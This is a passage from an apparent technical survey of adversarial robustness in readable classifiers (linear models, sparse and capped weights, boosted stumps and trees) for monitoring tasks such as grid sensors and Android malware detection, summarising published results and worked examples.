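Being able to calculate a linear model's weakness does not mean that a nonlinear model would be stronger. Fawzi and colleagues found one condition under which it can be. For two equally common classes and a linear score with no intercept, they proved that

average flip distance ≤ ½ × (distance between the class means) + 2MR

Here distances are in ℓ2, R is the error rate and M is a bound on the size of any input. The reason is easiest to see for a model that makes no errors. Its average flip distance is the average of y × z divided by ‖w‖₂. Because the score is linear, this average depends only on the two class means. Its largest value is half the distance between the means, reached when the weights point straight from one mean to the other. If two classes have similar means and differ in some other way, a linear model may still be accurate, but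 then it cannot be robust.

Their example uses four-pixel images, each containing either a vertical or a horizontal line. Images with vertical lines are also slightly brighter. No linear score can detect a line's direction, because every pixel belongs to a vertical line in one image and to a horizontal line in another. A linear classifier can still get every image right by adding up the brightness, but if each pixel is shifted by only 0.05, up for vertical lines and down for horizontal ones, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 is enough to fool it. A quadratic classifier, which multiplies pairs of pixels, can detect the direction, and fooling it takes an ℓ2 change of about 0.71.

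The same difficulty could arise in a monitor if a fault changed how two readings move together without changing their averages. For example, flow and pressure might normally rise and fall together but move in opposite directions during a leak. An engineer could add the product of the two readings as a new feature and keep the model short and readable, but the flip-distance formula would then no longer apply directly to the raw readings.

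Fawzi and colleagues also compared support vector machines on 4s and 5s from MNIST, after scaling each image to length 1. The last two models in the table use a radial basis function (RBF), which lets the boundary bend locally. A smaller RBF width allows sharper bends.

| Classifier | Test error | Average smallest change that flips the decision (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
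| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| RBF, larger width | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| RBF, smaller width | 0.5% | 0.32 |

The flexible models were more accurate and harder to fool. Some of their lead in robustness may be an artefact, because Fawzi and colleagues estimated the distances with a numerical search that can miss smaller harmful changes to a curved model. Linear models are also poorly suited to the task, since a single pixel means little by itself. Engineers usually design monitoring features so that their averages differ between events, and in that case the bound allows a linear model to be robust.

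In other cases, a very simple nonlinear step is enough. Schmidt and colleagues studied data in which every input is either +1 or −1 and agrees with a fixed pattern for its class slightly more often than not. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and each matches the pattern 60% of the time. A linear model that weights them equally scores an average of 2,000 in favor of the correct class, with random variation of only about 100, so it is almost never wrong. But an attacker who shifts every input by 0.2 toward the wrong class reduces that average to zero, and the model then does no better than chance.

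Suppose the monitor first replaces every input with +1 if it is zero or above, and with −1 otherwise. This removes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, with this step, a model trained on a single example can have a robust error of at most 1% for every ε below 1. Without it, a linear model needs far more training examples to withstand even a small ε, and above a certain ε no amount of data is enough. Thresholding the inputs hardly affects the model's readability, and a decision stump makes the same kind of cut.

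The benefit of thresholds depends on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed continuous readings that follow a bell curve around each class mean. For such data, every method needs many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, and a linear rule is close to the best possible. In their neural network experiments, thresholds greatly reduced the training data needed on MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

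Voltages and temperatures are more like the continuous case. A circuit breaker's position is naturally two-valued, but an attacker who controls that signal would probably flip it completely, and a threshold can't undo that. Thresholds are therefore most promising for analogue signals that normally stay near one of two levels.

### When accuracy and robustness conflict for every model

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes data on which no classifier of any kind can be both highly accurate and robust. For example, a monitor might have one strong indicator, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and 10,000 weak readings. Each weak reading has a mean of +0.03 for an alarm and −0.03 for normal operation, with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak reading is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only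 0.01, so it falls on the right side of zero more than 99% of the time.

An attacker who shifts every weak reading by 0.06 can make a real alarm's weak readings look exactly like those of normal operation. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier has a clean accuracy of 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against such an attacker is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong indicator. With p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

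The 19% figure comes from cases where the strong indicator and the weak readings disagree. Without an attack, this happens about 5% of the time, and the weak readings are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it can follow the strong indicator in at most a fifth of these disagreements. Under attack, the weak readings point the wrong way and disagree with the strong indicator in 95% of cases. The classifier is then right only when it follows the strong indicator, which it does at most a fifth of the time, so these cases add at most 19 percentage points to its accuracy. In the other 5% of cases, the strong indicator and the weak readings are both misleading.

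The theorem covers neural networks as well as logistic regression, so readability does not cause the conflict. Tsipras and colleagues also analyzed a linear support vector machine on similar data, in which the weak readings are slightly stronger. Ordinary training gives clean accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training makes the model use only the strong indicator, which gives 95% accuracy with or without an attack. They say the proof adapts easily to logistic regression. An operator who accepted the lower clean accuracy would get a much more robust model that is also easier to read, since it uses one indicator instead of 10,001.

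More training data does not remove this conflict, because it comes from the data's distribution. In other settings, the effect of robust training depends on how much data there is. In experiments by Tsipras and colleagues on MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples but reduced it when there were many. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) analysed linear classifiers on two-valued inputs like those of Schmidt and colleagues. In one regime, the gap between robust and ordinary training tended to widen at first as data was added, then narrowed and vanished. A utility that sees a small loss of accuracy from robust training in a pilot project should therefore measure it again on the full dataset.

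### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the conflict need not arise in practice, because real classes are often well separated. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. On such data, a classifier can assign each input to the class with the nearest example. It stays correct when an attacker moves an example by less than r, because the example is still within r of its own class and more than r from every other class. Perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy are therefore both possible for any attack budget below r.

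Yang and colleagues measured this separation in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ norm. After they excluded a few duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest distance between training images of different classes ranged from about three to 36 times the usual attack budget, depending on the dataset. The data in Tsipras and colleagues' theorem are not separated in this way, because the bell curves of the weak readings overlap and the strong indicator is sometimes wrong. The theorem also requires an attacker who can shift each weak reading by the full distance between its two class averages, whereas typical budgets for images are much smaller than the separation between classes.

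This is a good answer for images, but it shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists, and finding one is harder. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network had 93.8% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, while their most robust network had 84.7% and 52.3%. They attribute the remaining gap to current training methods, particularly their poor generalization to new examples. The classifier in their proof also has a boundary that can bend around each class. A linear model's boundary is straight, so separation between the classes is not enough; some straight boundary must also have a wide margin on both sides.

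Most of the linear model's fragility in Fawzi and colleagues' comparison of 4s and 5s was avoidable. On average, a training image was 0.72 from the nearest image of the other digit. A rule that copies the label of the nearest training image would therefore have had an average flip distance of at least half that, 0.36, on those images. The average was 0.32 for the RBF model with the smaller width, but only 0.08 for the linear model.

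Yang and colleagues measured separation only in images, and classes in monitoring data may be less well separated. Two patients with identical vital signs, for example, can have different outcomes. The separation is then zero, and no model can predict both outcomes correctly from those readings.

Engineers can make the same measurement on their own records, using the norm that fits the attacker they expect. For each event, they find the nearest event of another class and halve the distance. No classifier can label both events correctly and guarantee both labels against changes larger than this half-distance. If the half-distances are much larger than the linear model's flip distances, retraining the model robustly or replacing it with a nonlinear one may make the monitor harder to fool. If the half-distances are smaller than the largest change the attacker can make, a different classifier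 will not solve the problem, and the utility needs better sensors or a way to detect tampering.

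## Few large weights or many even ones

Designers of readable models usually keep the number of features small, on the assumption that an operator can check five readings more easily than fifty. In a linear model this means setting most weights to zero, which engineers call sparsity. The score then depends only on the few remaining features, so an attacker can control it by falsifying those readings alone. This is the most direct way a preference for readability could make a monitor easier to fool.

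### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical monitors read the same four sensors and have no intercept. The concentrated monitor has weights (4, 0, 0, 0) and the even monitor has weights (1, 1, 1, 1). When all four readings equal 1, both give a score of 4.

| | Concentrated (4, 0, 0, 0) | Even (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the attacker lowers the most useful sensor by 1 | 0 | 3 |
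| Score after the attacker lowers all four sensors by 0.25 | 3 | 3 |
| Smallest ℓ1 change that brings the score to zero | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest ℓ2 change | 1 | 2 |
| Smallest ℓ∞ change | 1 | 1 |

Both attacks change the readings by a total of 1. The sparse attack reduces the concentrated monitor's score to zero but lowers the even monitor's by only a quarter. The dense attack lowers each monitor's score by one point, because the absolute weights add up to 4 in both.

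This comparison assumes that the attacker can choose which sensor to break into. An intruder who breaks into one at random has a one in four chance of reaching the sensor that the concentrated monitor uses, and otherwise cannot affect its score. If a utility can protect one sensor much better than the rest, concentrating the weight there may be sensible.

The example also assumes that all four sensors are equally informative. If an event instead raises the first reading by 1 and the other three by only 0.2, a monitor with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 and one with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) scores 1.6. The even monitor is still harder to fool with an ℓ1 attack, since the attacker needs a total change of 1.6 instead of 1. But the concentrated monitor is harder to fool with an ℓ∞ attack. It withstands a shift of up to 1 in every sensor, while the even monitor fails at 1.6 / 4 = 0.4, because each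 weak sensor adds only 0.2 to the score but lets the attacker lower it by as much as the first sensor does. Sparsity can therefore help against dense attacks when the discarded readings are weak.

### Matching the weights to the attacker

Xu and colleagues proved that each regularisation penalty corresponds to an attacker whose budget is measured in the dual norm. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) used this result in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* to develop a rule for choosing the penalty.

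| Attacker's budget | Matching penalty | Weights it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, total change | Largest absolute weight (ℓ∞) | Many weights of equal size |
| ℓ2, Euclidean distance | ℓ2 norm, as in a standard support vector machine | Spread out, but unequal |
| ℓ∞, largest single change | Sum of absolute weights (ℓ1) | A few weights, with the rest zero |

The penalty that makes a model short is therefore the right choice against a dense attacker and the wrong one against a sparse attacker. Because of the shared budget in Xu and colleagues' theorem, the rule can be used to choose a penalty but not to predict how much tampering the model will survive.

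To measure how evenly a model spreads its weights, Demontis and colleagues divide the sum of the absolute weights by the number of features times the largest absolute weight:

E = ‖w‖₁ / (n × ‖w‖∞)

E is 1 when all the weights are equal in size and 1/n when only one is nonzero. It is 0.25 for the concentrated monitor, 1 for the even monitor and 3.5 / (3 × 2) = 0.58 for the pump monitor with weights of 2, 1 and −0.5. Multiplying E by n gives a rough count of the features that share the score, which is 1, 4 and 1.75 for these three monitors. That count is more useful for comparing models with different numbers of features, because a model with only one feature also has an E of 1.

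Penalising the largest weight produces an even model but not a short one. Once one weight has reached a given size, the training algorithm can raise every other weight to the same size without any further penalty, so even nearly useless features receive weight. Demontis and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise that also charges for the sum:

(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞

The octagonal regulariser is named for the octagon formed by plotting pairs of weights that incur equal penalties. Raising its setting ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, increases security but reduces sparsity. With ρ = 0.5, the penalty is 4 for the weights (4, 0, 0, 0), 3 for (2, 2, 0, 0) and 2.5 for (1, 1, 1, 1), whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty is 4 for all three. The octagonal regulariser discourages any one weight from dominating, but every extra nonzero weight still adds to the penalty, so weak features tend to drop out.

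Demontis and colleagues tested five penalties on spam and malicious PDF files against a white-box attacker. The spam filter recorded whether each of 200 words appeared in an email, and the attacker could add or remove words. The PDF detector counted occurrences of 114 keywords that correspond to actions in the file. The attacker could only add keywords to a PDF, since removing one might break the malicious file. Each run used 500 training and 500 test samples, and the results are averages over five runs.

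In both tasks, the support vector machine that penalised the largest weight lost performance most slowly as the attacker changed more features. The octagonal version used far fewer features and was still reasonably secure, and Demontis and colleagues describe the loss of security as marginal. They illustrated the other half of the rule with a single image of a handwritten digit, on which the standard ℓ2 model and one that mixed ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties held up better against an ℓ2 attack. The experiments were small, and the tuning procedure rewarded evenness and sparsity as well as accuracy, but the pattern matches the theory's prediction.

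The PDF results also showed a weakness in E. The octagonal model's weights were less even than the standard model's, but the octagonal model was more secure. An attacker who can only add keywords can exploit only the negative weights, which count as evidence that a file is harmless. A large positive weight does not help this attacker, but it lowers E. A measure of evenness should therefore count only the weights that the expected attacker can exploit.

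### Capping the weights of a malware detector

Much the same group at the University of Cagliari, working with researchers in Braunschweig, ran a larger test in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2017). They studied Drebin, a linear support vector machine that detects malicious Android apps. Drebin records which permissions, system calls, web addresses and other items an app contains, without running it. Each item is a feature with the value 1 if present and 0 if absent, so an ℓ1 budget limits the number of features that can be changed.

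The secure version, Sec-SVM, adds one rule to training, which is that every weight must stay between a lower and an upper limit. Changing K features can never lower the score by more than the sum of the K largest absolute weights, so limiting each weight forces the attacker to make more changes. The limits came from a search that rewarded accuracy on untampered apps and, to a much smaller extent, accuracy under simulated attack.

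Demontis and colleagues used about 121,000 harmless and 5,600 malicious apps, kept the 10,000 most informative features and averaged ten runs. The white-box attacker changed features in order from largest to smallest absolute weight, adding those that made an app look harmless and removing those that made it look malicious. The attacker could not change some features, because removing a permission, for example, would stop the app from working. The detection threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless apps.

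The standard model's detection rate dropped to 60% after the attacker changed two features, while Sec-SVM's dropped that far only after 15. Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though the ratio is 7.5. The largest weight averaged about 2.5 in the standard model and 0.5 in Sec-SVM.

They describe the loss in clean accuracy as slight. A third model, which averaged 50 linear classifiers trained on random subsets of the apps and features, had a largest weight of about 1 and the best clean detection rate, above 96%. It may therefore be possible to make weights somewhat more even without reducing clean accuracy, or even to improve it by averaging out errors.

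With the caps in place, the attack also changed from mostly adding harmless-looking features, as it did against the standard model, to mostly removing suspicious ones. Removing features without breaking the app is harder than adding them. The search had set a tighter cap on the weights for harmless features than on those for malicious ones, so the attacker gained less by adding harmless features to Sec-SVM's input. In a control room, an engineer could similarly set lower caps on the weights for the sensors that are easiest to falsify.

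This protection requires a long model. Sec-SVM gives almost all of its 10,000 features the same absolute weight, so nobody could read it as a whole. But the standard model used the same 10,000 features, so the comparison is between two unreadable linear models. It shows that even weights help against sparse attacks, but it does not test how a model with ten features would have fared.

### Later tests of the capped model

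Later researchers have confirmed that capping the weights helps but falls well short of a complete defence. A 2025 competition on Android malware included Drebin and Sec-SVM as baselines. Entrants trained their detectors on apps from 2017 to 2019 and were tested on apps from 2020 to 2022, with false alarms limited to 1%. The winning team reports the results in *DeepTrust* (2025), named after its entry, a chain of neural networks trained against attacks. The team also tested an XGBoost model that it had tuned for accuracy but not hardened against attacks.

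| Features changed | Drebin | Sec-SVM | XGBoost | DeepTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.3% | 75.4% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 15.0% | 0.2% | 43.3% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 10.6% | 0% | 33.8% |
| 100 | 0% | 5.4% | 0% | 19.9% |

Here, evenly spread weights lowered clean detection by about two percentage points but preserved some detection where the standard model had almost none. The undefended opaque model did no better than the undefended linear one, so opacity by itself gave no protection. DeepTrust's developers reported its lead themselves, but the result suggests that a more flexible model can gain more from hardening than a linear one can.

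The loss can be much larger than two points. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) describes a Sec-SVM with a tighter cap of 0.25, chosen so that the AUC would fall by no more than 2%. Of 5,952 malicious test apps, the standard model detected 5,330 (90%) and Sec-SVM detected 4,108 (69%). Each model used its own threshold, so different false alarm rates may explain part of the gap. Even so, a small loss of AUC can come with a large loss of detection at the threshold operators use.

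A more serious objection in the same paper is that counting changed features overstates the protection, because the attacker's effort does not grow in proportion to the count. Earlier tests had let the attacker switch individual features on and off. In this paper's test, the attacker cut working pieces of code out of harmless apps and transplanted them into malicious ones, where they never ran. Each piece brought many features with it. The attacker had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but every modified app that was successfully built evaded detection by both models. The transplant usually took less than 100 seconds.

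Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, attribute the problem to summing evidence, because enough harmless items can always outweigh the malicious ones, however evenly the model spreads its weights. They propose a monotone model, whose score never falls when someone adds a feature. Their detector uses the strongest piece of evidence in each of many learned channels instead of the sum. None of five kinds of attack evaded it, even with up to 100 pieces of transplanted code. Monotonicity guarantees this result as long as attackers only add features.

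A linear model becomes monotone if it has no negative weights, and it stays as readable as before. But it cannot use evidence that something is harmless. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier monotone detector that lost about 13% of its detection rate for this reason, although their own detector largely avoided the loss by using a more complicated model. A monotone model could suit a network monitor that counts suspicious events, if an intruder can add harmless traffic but cannot erase the events. It would be less useful in a control room, where someone who has taken over a sensor can usually lower its reading as easily as raise it.

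### When sparsity is the defence

Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers*, protect a linear model by making the data sparse rather than the weights, so their finding only seems to be the opposite. Many natural signals are nearly sparse, meaning that a suitable mathematical transform can describe them with a few large coefficients and many close to zero. Marzi and colleagues place a filter, called a sparsifying front end, before the classifier. It transforms each input, keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

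A dense attack makes many small changes, and the filter removes all of them except those that fall on the K surviving coefficients. Marzi and colleagues proved that when the attacker knows the weights but is unaware of the filter, the filter reduces the shift to roughly K/N of its former size, where N is the number of inputs. The reduction is somewhat smaller for a white-box attacker. The proof treats the weights as random and requires the smallest surviving coefficient to be large compared with ε, so that the attacker cannot change which coefficients survive.

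The test used images of the digits 3 and 7, with pixel values from −1 to 1 and ε = 0.25. The filter kept 2% of each image's coefficients, or about 16.

| | Linear classifier alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| Attacker knows the weights only | 0% | 97.3% |
| Attacker knows the weights and the filter | 0% | 94.6% |

The 94.6% is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The white-box attack is optimal only while the same coefficients survive, which Marzi and colleagues say is approximately true for these images. A stronger attack might remove some of those coefficients.

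A hypothetical example shows why this result does not conflict with the malware studies. Suppose a monitor has 100 channels, each with a weight of 0.1. A fault raises three channels by 5 and leaves the others at zero, so the score is 1.5. If an attacker lowers every channel by 0.2, the score falls by 2 and the monitor misses the fault. A filter that keeps only the three largest deviations, in either direction, limits the loss to 3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06. If the attacker instead takes over one idle channel and reports −15, the score without the filter falls to zero. With the filter, the false reading displaces one of the three genuine ones, and the score falls to 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5. The filter nearly eliminates the effect of the dense attack but makes the sparse attack slightly more damaging.

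The monitor's weights are also perfectly even. Only three channels affect any one decision, but a different fault would involve another three, so no fixed handful of sensors determines every alarm. An operator could benefit too, with only a few contributions to check for each event, provided that the filter works on recognisable readings rather than abstract coefficients.

Sparse weights can also protect against dense attacks, as the norm match predicts. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (Steunou, Druilhe and Saue, 2025) compares two ways of condensing images before classifying them. Principal component analysis replaces the pixels with a smaller number of weighted sums, and its sparse variant builds each sum from only a few pixels. A small neural network lost accuracy more slowly under attack when it used the sparse sums. For a linear classifier,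 the paper applies the same flip-distance formula to the weights on the original pixels. Sparse sums tend to reduce the dual norm of those weights, but they can also reduce the score, so an engineer has to calculate the distance rather than assume it improves.

Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) reports that training image classifiers against ℓ∞ attacks makes their outputs depend strongly on fewer pixels, and that this effect grows with the training budget. Its theory predicts no such effect for ℓ2 attacks.

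### Counting sensors

Whether a monitor should use few large weights or many even ones depends on how many sensors an attacker can plausibly reach and how many features each sensor feeds. In the full feature set of the power-grid study, each of the 20 selected measurement units supplied a magnitude and an angle for three modes in three channels, which made up 18 of the 378 features. Each unit also influenced the 18 frequency and damping features that all the units share. One captured unit therefore changes many features at once, as a piece of transplanted code does.

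Even weights on features can therefore hide a heavy dependence on one sensor. Suppose a monitor has ten features, each with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1 during a fault, so the score is 5. Plausibility checks stop the attacker from changing any feature by more than 2. If each feature comes from a different sensor, one captured sensor can lower the score by at most 1, and the attacker needs five of them to silence the alarm. If six of the features come from the same sensor, that sensor alone can lower the score by 6, even though E is 1 in both cases.

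To check this, an engineer can take each sensor, multiply the absolute weight of every feature it feeds by the largest change that would pass the plausibility checks, and add up the results. The sum of the k largest totals is the most that an attacker with k sensors can shift the score, and any alarm whose score exceeds it is certified against that attacker. If a feature depends on several sensors, as the grid's modes do, it has to be counted in each sensor's total. Sensors that share a gateway or a password should count as one, because a single intrusion reaches them all.

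Under the same limit on changes, a monitor with eight equally weighted features, each from its own independent sensor, would keep half its score if an attacker captured two of the sensors. Eight features are few enough to read. A monitor that relied only on the best sensor would be even shorter, but it would fail as soon as the attacker captured that sensor.

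## Trees and boosted stumps: readable but not linear

Decision trees and boosted stumps compare readings with thresholds instead of multiplying them by weights. A small tree or a few stumps can be as easy to read as a small logistic regression, so an operator worried about the weaknesses of a linear score could switch to one. In the power-grid test, boosted stumps kept more of their AUC than logistic regression did against an attacker who did not know the model. That is some evidence for switching, but an earlier experiment on handwritten digits is evidence against it.

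### Accurate trees that were easy to fool

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, trained seven models to distinguish 2s from 6s in MNIST. They then took 100 test images that all seven classified correctly and looked for the smallest pixel change that would make each model misclassify each image.

| Model | Test error | Resistance to small changes |
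|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 80 trees | 0.20% | In the weakest pair in all four norms |
| Boosted trees, 1,000 trees | 0.25% | In the weakest pair in all four norms |
| Logistic regression, ℓ1 penalty | 1.5% | Stronger than the trees, weaker than with an ℓ2 penalty |
| Logistic regression, ℓ2 penalty | 1.5% | Stronger than with an ℓ1 penalty |
| Two groups of 30 linear classifiers | 0.20% | Very similar to the neural network |
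| Neural network, three hidden layers | 0.25% | Very similar to the linear groups |
| Support vector machine with RBF | 0.25% | Apparently the hardest to fool |

The tree ensembles were easier to fool than logistic regression under all four measures of perturbation size (ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞), even though logistic regression made at least six times as many errors on ordinary images. Simpler models are therefore not always easier to fool. The ℓ1 penalty made logistic regression less robust, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to large weights on a few pixels.

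To find the smallest changes, they wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. One set of unknowns records whether each threshold test in the ensemble is true or false, and another records which leaf, or end point, each tree reaches. The constraints keep these values consistent (a pixel below 0.3 must also be below 0.5) and require the sum of the trees' outputs to cross zero. A solver then finds the smallest change that meets the constraints. Tree ensembles have no gradients, as *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) points out, so a weak attack can make them look safer than they are, but an exact solver avoids this problem.

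The results for trees and logistic regression are exact. For the neural network and the RBF model, Kantchelian and colleagues could only search numerically and may have missed smaller changes, so those two models may be weaker than they look. The team also tuned every model on the test set and studied only one task. Neither 1,000 trees nor a logistic regression with up to 784 weights is readable, so the experiment tests only whether simplicity makes a model weak. Simplicity did not have that effect on these digits.

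Kantchelian and colleagues then hardened the boosted trees. In each round of boosting, they altered up to 28 pixels in a copy of each training image, choosing the changes that hurt the current model most, and trained the next tree on the originals and copies together. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20% and withstood ℓ0 attacks better than any other model in the comparison, but it was significantly easier to fool than the original boosted trees under the other three norms. The solver could not finish on the hardened model, so the ℓ0 result may overstate its robustness, although its losses under the other norms are certain. A utility that hardens a tree model against an attacker who controls a few sensors should therefore retest it against small errors across all sensors.

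### Where the thresholds lie

A small change in a reading changes a linear score only slightly, but a tree's output stays the same until the reading crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. How easily an attacker can fool a tree therefore depends on how close its thresholds are to ordinary readings.

Suppose a sensor reads 0.2 and 0.3 in two normal cases and 0.8 and 0.9 in two alarms. Thresholds of 0.31 and 0.55 both classify all four cases correctly. Ordinary training scores them equally because the score depends only on which cases fall on each side. But with a threshold of 0.31, an attacker can cause a false alarm by raising a reading of 0.3 by 0.01. With 0.55, the attacker needs a change of about 0.25 to cause a false alarm or hide a real one.

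In *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) trained boosted trees on the same 2s and 6s. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1, and the ordinary model often placed its thresholds very close to one of those values. When they trained the model to resist pixel changes of up to 0.3, nearly all its thresholds lay between 0.3 and 0.7. The ordinary model's thresholds probably explain much of the fragility that Kantchelian and colleagues measured. In a short model, an engineer can look for the same fault by comparing each threshold with the usual readings on either side of it.

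### Certifying boosted stumps exactly

For a linear score, one formula gives the worst change. For tree ensembles in general, finding it is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Boosted stumps are an exception, because their score is additive and an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker move every feature independently of the rest. The worst case for the whole score is therefore the sum of the worst cases for the separate features. Andriushchenko and Hein calculate it in four steps:

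1. Group the stumps by the feature they test.
2. For each feature, find the thresholds that the attacker can make the reading cross. These divide the attacker's range into intervals, and the group's total output is constant within each interval.
3. Take the interval with the most harmful total.
4. Add these totals over all features. If the sum still gives the correct class, no change within the budget can alter the decision.

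The slowest step is sorting the thresholds, so the method takes little time even for a model with thousands of stumps.

A hypothetical monitor has three stumps. The first adds 1.0 to the score if x₁ is at least 0.50 and subtracts 1.0 otherwise. The second does the same with 0.6 for x₂ and a threshold of 0.30, and the third with 0.5 for x₃ and a threshold of 0.70. A positive score sounds the alarm. During a real fault, the readings are (0.58, 0.60, 0.74).

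| Budget ε | Lowest possible x₁, x₂, x₃ | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58, 0.60, 0.74 | 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.53, 0.55, 0.69 | 1.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 1.1 |
| 0.10 | 0.48, 0.50, 0.64 | −1.0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.9 |

At ε = 0.05, the attacker can push only x₃ below its threshold, so the score stays positive and the alarm is certified. At ε = 0.10, the attacker can also push x₁ below its threshold, and the alarm fails. The worst-case score falls in steps, from 2.1 to 1.1 once ε passes 0.04 and then to −0.9 once ε passes 0.08. If many events lie at a similar distance from the same threshold, a slightly larger budget can therefore undo many certificates at once. For this reason, an engineer should calculate robust accuracy for a range of budgets.

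The second and third steps matter when several stumps test the same feature. Suppose one stump adds 1.0 if x₁ is at least 0.50 and subtracts 1.0 otherwise, while another subtracts 0.4 if x₁ is at least 0.60 and adds 0.4 otherwise. With x₁ = 0.58 and ε = 0.10, the attacker can report any value from 0.48 to 0.68. The stumps' total is −0.6 below 0.50, 1.4 between the thresholds and 0.6 from 0.60 upwards, so the worst case is −0.6. Adding each stump's worst output separately would give −1.4, but x₁ cannot be both below 0.50 and at least 0.60. That sum is still a safe bound because it never understates the damage.

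Steps also limit how much an attacker who controls one sensor can change the score. In the three-stump monitor, falsifying x₁ lowers the score by at most 2.0, which leaves 0.1, and the other two sensors have less effect. The alarm therefore stays on whatever false value any single sensor reports. Logistic regression gives this guarantee only if the monitor limits the readings it accepts. The guarantee depends on how evenly the weight is spread across the stumps. If the first stump were worth 1.2 instead of 1.0, a false x₁ alone could lower the score to −0.1 and turn off the alarm.

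### Training stumps to resist attack

Andriushchenko and Hein use the same calculation in training. In each round, the algorithm tries every feature with a set of possible thresholds and works out the model's worst-case loss with each new stump added. The thresholds lie just outside the range within which an attacker could move each training reading. For any one threshold, finding the best pair of outputs is a convex problem, so any minimum the search finds is the best one. Each round therefore adds the best available stump, but the final model may not be the best possible.

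The table gives the results on two medical datasets and the digits, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.

| Data | ε | Clean error: ordinary → robust training | Robust error: ordinary → robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 2.9% → 5.1% | 98.5% → 10.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 24.7% → 27.3% | 54.5% → 31.8% |
| MNIST, 2s and 6s | 0.3 | 1.7% → 3.0% | 99.9% → 9.2% |

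Ordinary boosted stumps failed almost completely under attack on breast cancer and the digits, so their form alone gives little protection. Robust training prevented most of those failures but added between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points to the clean error. In relative terms, the clean error on breast cancer and the digits rose by more than three quarters. A hospital might accept that increase if it expected tampering, but not if it thought an attack very unlikely.

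The gain on diabetes is less impressive than it looks. About 65% of the cases are positive, so a classifier that always predicted positive would be wrong about 35% of the time, even under attack. The robust stumps improved on this by only about three percentage points.

Both medical datasets have fewer than a dozen features, so an engineer could plot the whole stump model as a few step-shaped curves and see what robust training had changed. But Andriushchenko and Hein did not test logistic regression, so we cannot tell from their results whether robustly trained stumps are safer than a robustly trained linear model.

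They also tested boosted trees with up to four levels of splits, which are usually hard to interpret. Exact certification is too slow for large ensembles of these trees, so they trained with the cruder bound, which adds up the worst output of each tree. On seven of eight datasets, the hardened trees had a lower robust error than the hardened stumps, by 1.3 to 6.7 percentage points. On breast cancer, the trees had a clean error of 0.7% and a robust error of 6.6%, against 5.1% and 10.9% for the stumps. The exception was diabetes, where the trees' robust error of 35.7% was no better than always predicting a positive result.

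The result on the seven datasets is direct evidence that choosing a readable model can reduce robustness. Ordinarily trained trees also had a lower robust error than ordinarily trained stumps on six of the seven, although on three of those six, both models failed on more than 80% of cases. On all but one of the seven datasets, hardening the stumps improved robustness much more than switching from hardened stumps to hardened trees would. On the digits, for example, robust training cut the stumps' robust error by about 91 points, and switching to hardened trees would cut it by another five.

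Training trees against a provable bound made them more robust than adding examples from an attack to the training data. On breast cancer data, boosted trees trained with examples from a simple random-search attack had a robust error of 27.0%. An earlier method, from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), reduced this to 13.1%. It estimates the worst change at each split, because an exact calculation would take exponential time. Andriushchenko and Hein's method, which uses a provable bound, halved the error again.

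### Separated classes and short risk scores

Yang and colleagues showed that a robust classifier always exists when examples of different classes lie well apart, but that classifier might be too complicated to read. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) studied when a small tree is enough. They proved that if each of the d features lies between −1 and 1 and the data are r-separated, some tree of depth at most 6d/r classifies every training example correctly and robustly.

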